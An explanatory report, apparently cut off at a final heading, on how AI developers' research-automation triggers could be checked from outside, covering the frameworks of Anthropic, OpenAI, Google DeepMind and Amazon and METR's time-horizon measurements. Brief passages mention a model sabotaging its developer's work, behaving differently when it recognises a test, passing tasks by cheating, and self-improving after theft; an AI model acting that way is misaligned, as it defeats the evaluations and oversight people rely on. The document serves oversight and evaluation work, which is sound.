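# Checking AI research-automation triggers from outside: potential speedup versus realized speedup

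## What is a research-automation trigger, and what would it mean to check one from outside?

A research-automation trigger is a stated condition about AI's contribution to AI research that, once met, calls for stronger safeguards, reporting or review. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put such triggers in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a public document in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first companies adopted it that September. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

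A trigger is the "if" part of an if-then commitment, a term Karnofsky (2024) uses in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Once a model has a named capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must hold back release or further development until they are. The protections usually include tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Eight of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting development altogether.

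Many of the same frameworks also contain triggers for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which describe harm someone could do with the model itself, whereas a research-automation trigger mostly concerns later models.

### Why faster AI research counts as a risk

The mathematician I. J. Good described the worry behind research-automation triggers in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, which *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats both ideas as speculative.

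A speedup short of an intelligence explosion would be enough to justify a trigger. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top AI research teams had at most a few hundred people each. A model that could stand in for those people might amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, works through a threefold speedup. Suppose that every twelve months, a company's software improvements halve the computing power it needs to train a model of a given ability. At three times that pace, each halving takes four months, so a year brings an eightfold reduction instead of a twofold one. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year with no extra training compute, but from a far more capable starting point.

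Safeguards, laws and outside scrutiny do not speed up when AI research does. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may not recognise new threats in time to respond, and that a stolen model able to do research could keep improving itself in the thief's hands. The paper therefore treats the arrival of strong research ability as a natural deadline for having protections ready. Davidson adds that a company can currently tell roughly how fast a rival is moving by estimating the rival's stock of chips, and that rapid progress in software alone would make this outside check useless.

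Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster research would also bring forward AI's benefits and could help defenders as much as attackers. Shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could limit the acceleration. They are more worried about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human understanding and control the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow that gap by freeing researchers to review more, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than anyone can read. They consider the net effect an open empirical question, which is a reason to measure it.

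### Could, and has

A capability-based trigger is met when a model could speed up or take over research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It depends on potential speedup, the acceleration the model would provide if a developer used it fully. A usage-based trigger is met when AI use has sped up research or AI progress. It depends on realized speedup, the acceleration that has occurred and can be attributed to AI.

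At an invented company, Northgate Labs, the newest model is good enough that teams organised around it would finish in six months what now takes them a year, so the potential speedup is 2. But Northgate's researchers distrust the model, the security team has not cleared it for the main codebase, and staff give it about a tenth of their work. If the model halves the time that tenth takes, the whole job takes 95% as long as before, and the realized speedup is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Northgate would have to act now under a framework with the trigger "a model could double the pace of research", but not under one with the trigger "AI use has doubled the pace of research".

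Northgate could meet the second trigger later without any change to the model. A memo clearing the tool for general use might be enough. A developer that checks its triggers only when it finishes a new model would not notice when this happened.

On these definitions, a model's potential speedup is always at least as large as the speedup it has already produced, so a capability-based trigger set at the same multiple should fire first. A trigger based on realized speedup is still useful, in part because tests of potential can miss things. Karnofsky notes that AI might speed up research through abilities unlike those of human researchers, in which case a test modelled on human jobs would measure the wrong abilities. His proposed trigger for AI research is therefore either AI that can do the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or AI that by any mechanism dramatically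 accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024.

Davidson also wants both. His first warning sign is an observed doubling in the pace of software progress, plausibly because of AI, so that three years' worth of progress at the 2020–23 pace happens within 18 months. This sign gives useful warning if acceleration builds gradually. But if a single model takes a company from normal speed to triple speed, the company spends almost no time at double speed and gets almost no warning. His second sign therefore comes from testing whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own.

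The usage-based kind is harder to check because it includes a claim about cause. Northgate's progress might double because it bought twice as many chips. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a three-step procedure for spotting an increase in the rate of AI progress: quantify progress, set a baseline trend, and see whether a model breaks the trend. This procedure doesn't identify what broke the trend. Davidson considers a broken trend enough reason for the company to pause, at least temporarily, while it finds the cause.

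### What makes a trigger testable

Karnofsky calls these conditions tripwires, and gives five criteria for a good one. It should connect to a plausible account of how harm would come about. Keeping the risk low should plausibly take difficult protections, since easy ones need no advance commitment. Without them the damage should be potentially very large; he looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The capability might emerge fairly soon. And the description of the tripwire should be able to guide the design of tests for it. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

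The criterion about test design matters most here. Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that someone could in principle run. Simpler tests can then check for abilities a model would need to pass the limit eval, and a model that fails one very probably lacks the capability. This doesn't work if the tripwire is worded vaguely, and it can fail even when the wording is precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with a fairly exact numerical definition of one research threshold, but objects that the company gave no indication of how it would measure it.

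Karnofsky's criterion leaves open who can run the test. He sets transparency and accountability aside as separate problems, and in his description of how to look for accelerating progress, AI developers track their own models. Northgate may therefore be able to test a trigger that no one else can check.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training to bring out that ability). Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time humans need, and find the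 task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours.

None of these measures what happens when people use the model at work. The standard tool for that is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that a difference in results reflects the AI and not the choice of person or task. Such trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the open-source developers in its study were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

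The last term is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access between March and June 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. Without such access, an outsider might not know that Northgate's model exists.

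### Four questions for an outside check

External verifiability is how far someone independent of the developer can confirm or refute a claim about whether a trigger has been met. It helps to ask who is checking which claim, with what evidence, and with what confidence.

Outside checkers differ in what they can see and how freely they can report it. A journalist, a hired auditor and a government inspector, for example, have very different powers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models.

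An outside check needs to specify which claim it is testing, because a single document can contain several. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who checked only whether the risk was low would have confirmed Anthropic's claim and missed the possible threshold crossing.

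The weakest of three grades of evidence comes from reading the developer's statement and judging whether its argument is coherent. This can reveal weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report with the help of some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. But a poorly supported conclusion can still be true, and someone who reads only the statement usually cannot tell whether it is.

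A stronger check is to inspect the developer's records. METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes it, a small team spent 11 weeks on internal model scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The strongest check is to repeat the measurement independently, as METR does when it runs its own capability tests on public models, most recently in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For Northgate the grades would look like this:

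| Grade of checking | "The model could double research pace" | "AI use has doubled research pace" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the statement | Assess the test results Northgate publishes | Assess the speedup figure Northgate publishes |
| Inspect the records | Go through transcripts and scores from Northgate's own tests | Go through usage logs, staffing, computing budgets and past model scores; interview staff |
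| Repeat the measurement | Run fresh tests on the model | Run a trial among Northgate's staff, or re-estimate the pace of progress from raw data |

The grade applies only to whoever did the checking, not to people who read the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although METR inspected records, the public still has to rely largely on a statement, now one from an independent party that marks the gaps.

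Confidence is the hardest of the four to specify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which would make explicit the assumptions needed to trust a given audit. One result of a test can also justify more confidence than the other. Davidson's test of research ability only has to be easy enough that a model failing it could not plausibly triple the pace of progress, so it doesn't have to measure the speedup accurately. A clear failure is therefore strong evidence that the trigger has not been met, while a pass is only weak evidence that it has.

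### A working hypothesis

According to the bottom row of the table, an evaluator needs the model to check the capability-based trigger, and Northgate's people or data to check the usage-based one. A reasonable hypothesis is that model access is enough to check the first kind of trigger, while the second kind requires information that only the company holds.

Either half could be wrong. Model access may not be enough if the evaluator gets the public model while staff use a better one, or if nobody outside can elicit the model's abilities as well as the company can. "Double" also means double relative to how Northgate works now, which is private information. Davidson suggests that when a model passes the test but the company doubts it would speed things up much, the company should run a trial with a small number of employees. That trial would no longer test the model alone.

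But companies publish quite a lot. METR (2026) estimated from figures on Anthropic's code output that its researchers might be more than twice as productive as before AI. METR also lists reasons why new code may not be equivalent to old code, starting with verbosity, and says internal Anthropic data could resolve at least some of the doubt. If public figures could narrow the range of estimates enough to show whether a company has crossed a trigger, the second half of the hypothesis would fail too.

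## What do developers' current triggers say, and which private facts do they refer to?

Each trigger at Northgate Labs contained one simple claim, but a single clause in a real trigger can combine an ability, a price, a comparison with the past and a theory about causes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have published research-automation triggers. Most of the clauses in them, including some of the capability-based ones, refer to at least one fact that only the company knows.

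### Anthropic: replacement or doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed wording. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still listed as current on the policy page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The trigger covers AI that could take over the work of large, first-rate research teams, or make them dramatically faster, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers.

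Anthropic will treat the trigger as met if it determines that either of two conditions holds, called here the replacement clause and the doubling clause. The replacement clause is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The doubling clause is met if the pace of AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

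The replacement clause is capability-based, since Anthropic can meet it without anyone losing a job. But it also depends on the company's payroll. If Northgate employs 500 researchers at an average cost of $1 million a year, its model would have to be able to do their combined work for at most $2.5 billion. An evaluator with access to the model could give it samples of research work and count the tokens it used. The evaluator would also need to know what the 500 researchers do, what Northgate pays them, and what it costs Northgate to produce a token, which is not the price customers pay.

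Showing that a company has not met this clause is much easier than showing that it has. The model has to replace the entire research staff, so one clear gap rules it out, whatever the payroll. If the model cannot do something that many research engineers do every week, the evaluator can stop there. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, reports that the model does not seem close to replacing the staff. An outsider with good access could plausibly confirm a judgement like that.

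To meet the doubling clause, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI. This is a higher bar than making researchers twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests very tentatively that doubling the rate of progress might take a tenfold speedup of their work. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

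Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or general productivity gains. And it must seem likely that if the trend continues, it will lead to even greater acceleration.

The historical baseline is the easiest part for an outsider to check, because Anthropic's older models are public and people can still test many of them. But a release date does not show when the company finished a model or how much computing power went into it. The expected rate is harder to check because it describes what would have happened without AI's help, so there is no record of it. An outsider would have to judge the reasoning behind Anthropic's estimate or make a separate estimate from the same private data.

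"Plausible" is a low standard of proof, so Anthropic does not have to prove that automation caused the doubling. This makes the trigger easier to meet and therefore more cautious, but it also makes an outside check less conclusive, because two competent reviewers could look at the same staffing and computing records and disagree about what is plausible.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds. The lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in training compute and in how efficiently algorithms use it.

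Anthropic found the lower threshold hard to apply, even though an entry-level job looks like something an evaluator could imitate in a test. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

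Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, came two weeks later. It separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged that honesty about such constraints is better on balance than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. Version 3.4 has no counterpart to the old entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences.

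Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. If Northgate's researchers doubled their output of code and ideas but had to wait for chips to test them, Northgate would meet the trigger on the productivity reading but could be far from meeting it on the capabilities reading. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the capabilities reading.

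In its version history, Anthropic describes this as a minor update that does not significantly change the substance. In the policy's own changelog, it also calls the revision mostly a clarification, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" that bring the wording closer to what it had meant. Anyone who had interpreted the trigger as a measure of productivity, and was checking it that way, would have had to switch to a different measure with a higher threshold.

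The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose Northgate is running out of easy ideas, and its progress would have dropped to half its former pace without AI. With AI, it keeps going at the old pace. The realized speedup is 2, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that its trigger should not apply in such a case. It reasoned that the trigger is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, whereas progress may well continue at the same rate if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI. The company conceded in the same note that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

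So the doubling clause is narrower than "AI use has doubled the pace of research". It requires progress to become visibly faster, with AI as a plausible reason. If a company's capabilities are advancing at their old rate, an outsider can conclude that the trigger has not been met and does not need to estimate how slow progress would have been without AI. But the clause can miss a company that has become heavily dependent on AI research labour.

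This revision took effect a week before 15 July. METR thinks the models from that date may already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because 1.97 is so close to 2, a small change to the baseline can change whether the threshold counts as crossed.

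Anthropic then announced, on different grounds, that it had met the trigger. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document filed on 10 November ahead of its planned share sale. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research.

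There is good reason to let a company act on an expectation, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But in the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but lists them among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore knows that the trigger has been met but has almost no way to check why.

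Cotra argues that Anthropic did not need to rely on expectations because, judging from METR's public findings, the company seems to have already crossed the threshold on observed progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version. If Cotra is right, the observed evidence and the forecast support the same conclusion, and the choice between "observe" and "expect" matters mostly to whoever has to check the claim.

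### OpenAI: High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework treats this as a capability, but "impact" could also mean how much the model is actually helping the staff. Northgate's researchers barely use a very good model, so that model would reach High under the first reading but not the second.

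An evaluator could test whether the model does the work of a mid-career engineer, and a clear failure would count against the High level on either reading. A pass would not settle the comparison with 2024, because how much an extra engineer would have helped an OpenAI researcher then depends on what was holding that researcher back. If it was a shortage of chips, the engineer would have helped less. OpenAI has records from 2024, but it can't go back and test the effect of adding an engineer.

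At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives two ways to reach that level. The capability-based "leading indicator", a sign that should appear before the acceleration does, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The usage-based "lagging indicator", which appears only afterwards, is a model causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

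OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generational improvement, and says that a fivefold speedup would cut this to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. This number is hard to derive from public dates. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, released it in full on 5 December, announced o3 on 20 December and released o3 the following April. The step therefore took between two weeks and seven months, depending on which dates one uses. The 20 weeks are presumably based on internal dates, which an outsider would need to check a claim that OpenAI was now five times as fast.

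"Causing" is also stricter than Anthropic's "plausible". Read literally, the lagging indicator requires someone to show that the model, rather than the new data centres, produced the acceleration.

### Google DeepMind and Amazon

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates the two kinds of trigger more clearly than the others do. Its acceleration level applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. Its automation level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a roughly comparable all-inclusive cost.

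The acceleration level is usage-based and includes no number, so Google DeepMind has to decide what "substantially" means. The automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement clause but has a tighter limit on cost. Its word "any" could mean every team or at least one team. If it means every team, one team that doesn't meet the condition is enough to rule the level out, as at Anthropic. If it means at least one, an outsider would have to know about every AI team at Google to rule the level out, including small teams with unusually routine work.

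Amazon's February 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that would pose severe risks. The clause mentions no staff, cost limit or baseline year.

### The private facts, clause by clause

| Clause | Type | What an outsider could test | Private facts it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement: could do the work of all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Capability-based | Whether the model fails at common research tasks; how many tokens it uses | Who the research staff are, what they do and cost; the cost of running the model |
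| Anthropic, doubling: capabilities progress at twice the baseline rate | Usage-based if observed, a forecast if expected | Whether scores of released models depart from their earlier trend | Scores and dates of unreleased models; the rate expected without AI; forecasts for future models |
| Anthropic, cause: automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | Usage-based | Whether the company's public explanation is coherent | Changes in headcount and computing power; how staff use AI |
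| OpenAI, High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Unclear | Whether the model can do such an engineer's tasks | How OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024; how much the model helps them now |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading: superhuman research scientist | Capability-based | Whether the model outperforms experts on research tasks | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging: a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Usage-based | Time between public releases | Internal start and finish dates; causes of the speedup |
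| Google DeepMind, automation: could do the work of any AI team at similar cost | Capability-based | Whether the model fails at common research tasks | What each team does; its all-inclusive cost; the cost of running the model |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: use of AI has substantially sped up progress | Usage-based | Whether scores of released models depart from their earlier trend | Internal use of the model; past internal rates; causes of the speedup |
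| Amazon: could replace researchers and automate frontier development | Capability-based | Whether the model can take a project from idea to deployment | None |

Only two clauses refer to no private facts, and they are the two vaguest. "Superhuman research scientist" doesn't specify what the system must be superhuman at, or compared with whom. Companies tend to make capability clauses more exact by tying them to their own staff, costs and past, because they know those best. Anthropic's factor of five, for example, gives the replacement clause a definite limit, but nobody can apply that limit without a payroll figure.

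This weakens the first half of the working hypothesis, that model access is enough to check a capability-based trigger. Model access is often enough to show that a company is well short of the trigger, but when the company is closer to it, the payroll and the cost of running the model also matter. These private facts are much easier to supply than those in the usage-based clauses. Northgate could give an evaluator its research payroll as a single number, but it has no such number for the cause of its speedup.

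### A proposed fix for OpenAI's wording

A May 2026 post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues mainly that the Critical level would come too late, that OpenAI alone judges it, and that nobody can measure it.

The complaint that OpenAI's lagging indicator applies too late rests mostly on arithmetic. If "several months" means six, a company running at five times its 2024 pace makes two and a half years of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the indicator applies. The post puts the total at roughly three years, on the generous assumption that the pace stops at five times, though it expects the pace to rise quickly to ten or twenty. The leading indicator does not help much, because by the time it applies the model is already better at AI research than the best people. The post contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The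 two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic's applies to overall capabilities and OpenAI's to the time between generations of models, but the gap is wide enough that the contrast still holds.

The post discusses who decides by looking at the safety document that OpenAI published with its GPT-5.5 model. Outside organisations tested the model for risks in biology and cyberattacks, leaving self-improvement as the framework's only tracked category without an external evaluator. The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

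The post's most relevant complaint is about measurement. OpenAI does not say how to measure a generational improvement, how to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent, or how long "several months" is. It gives no benchmark or method for the leading indicator. The post adds that even the best-measured trend is very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how quickly algorithms make early training more efficient, and its range is roughly threefold, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty".

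That last claim goes too far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic in October ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. That range is too wide to settle whether a twofold trigger was met, but it excludes a fivefold one. If OpenAI opened its records to the same extent, a reviewer might well be able to say that the company was far from its lagging indicator. A high threshold gives poor warning, but it is easier to rule out than a low one. The objections about undefined terms are stronger, because a reviewer with better data still wouldn't know what OpenAI meant by a "generation".

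OpenAI has not replied in the comments under the post. One commenter argued for stopping AI development immediately, and the author answered that this would be ideal but that a future red line is easier to agree on politically.

The post proposes that OpenAI should halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, and that an independent body should decide when this has happened. The author thinks a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

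The proposal has real advantages, since METR already publishes time horizons and the limit does not depend on OpenAI's payroll, 2024 baseline or internal dates. But a time horizon measures what a model can do, so the proposal replaces both of OpenAI's indicators with a different capability-based trigger. It is a reasonable stand-in for the leading indicator, though with a lower bar, because it requires a good researcher rather than a superhuman one. It does not measure the lagging indicator. Northgate's model could exceed a two-month time horizon while the company's researchers ignored it. Or thousands of copies of a model with a horizon of a few days could run enough experiments to speed up research several times over, well before the model reached the limit.

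The meaning of a two-month horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) warned in January that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All the tasks in its test suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The range of tasks the suite is meant to represent is also not precisely defined, so reasonable people could extend the trend in different ways and get quite different answers. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

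A 50% success rate is also little assurance that a model can carry out a research project. METR estimates that measuring horizons at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero. Nobody has 300 well-checked tasks that each take an expert two months.

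Even "two months" needs a definition, because it could mean about 350 hours of full-time work or the roughly 1,460 hours in two calendar months. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the post assumes, the 350-hour definition would give about seven months more warning.

The post estimated that the limit was "roughly, hopefully, two years" away, or about May 2028. Anthropic declared its own doubling trigger met in November 2026. If both are right, a limit meant to fix the problem of lateness would arrive some 18 months after a rival company had concluded that dramatic acceleration was under way or coming. It might still arrive before OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Horizons could also grow faster than the post assumed, for example if AI research speeds up.

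The demand for an independent judge does not depend on the time-horizon limit, and it is easier to defend. OpenAI could let an outside body decide whether the company had reached the existing Critical level, provided the body could also see the records. Anthropic's trigger has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself decides ("we determine") when it applies. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. An independent judge would remove the conflict of interest, but would still need to be told what counts as a generation, which months to compare and how much of a speedup must be due to AI.

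## How can an evaluator with model access test for potential speedup?

Suppose Northgate Labs gives an outside evaluator access to its newest model, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model could double the pace of research. The usual first step is to measure the model's time horizon on research tasks, which METR has made fairly routine. The evaluator then has to infer a research speedup from the time horizon, and there is no settled method for this.

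### Timing people and running the model

For most of 2026, METR's time-horizon suite had 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

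METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so an employee who already knew it would probably be faster.

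Human baseline times sometimes include help from AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let the people it timed on RE-Bench use AI assistance. That would make them faster, which makes the tasks look shorter and lowers the model's measured time horizon.

The evaluator needs a scaffold to run the model, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and then launches six attempts at each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating and check whether the token limit was too tight. The process takes at least one to two weeks. The evaluator has to assume that they have the right model and that it does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

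### From scores to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. The curve behind it, which METR (2026) sets out in full, is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It simplifies to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, *p(t)* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

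$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Say Northgate's model succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks that take people 1.2 hours, and on 50% of attempts at 12-hour tasks. Then *h* is 12 hours and *β* is ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.6. For a task that takes a 40-hour week, the formula gives a 33% chance of success. A model with the same 12-hour horizon but a *β* of 1 would succeed on 80% of attempts at three-hour tasks, and on only 23% of attempts at 40-hour tasks.

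Real data points do not lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 20 similar tasks count about as much as four or five unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its data (families, then tasks, then attempts) and refits the curve each time.

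A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks fell into each group could get a lot of reliable work out of such a model.

### How long are the horizons now?

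Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model on this measure in March 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was sensitive to choices that look minor. When METR counted the model as passing every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this is strictly better performance. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which pushed its halfway point further out. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

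In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model mostly fails, and METR was running out of them.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow from a 40-hour week to two months of full-time work, the limit proposed for OpenAI's red line, in about 11 months. But unless the new suite is far more precise than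 the old one, "about a week" could easily mean a few days or a few weeks.

Outside reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. A trigger set at a fixed horizon is therefore harder to check than one set on a change in the trend.

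Even the trend needs careful interpretation, because increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

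### Tests built from research work

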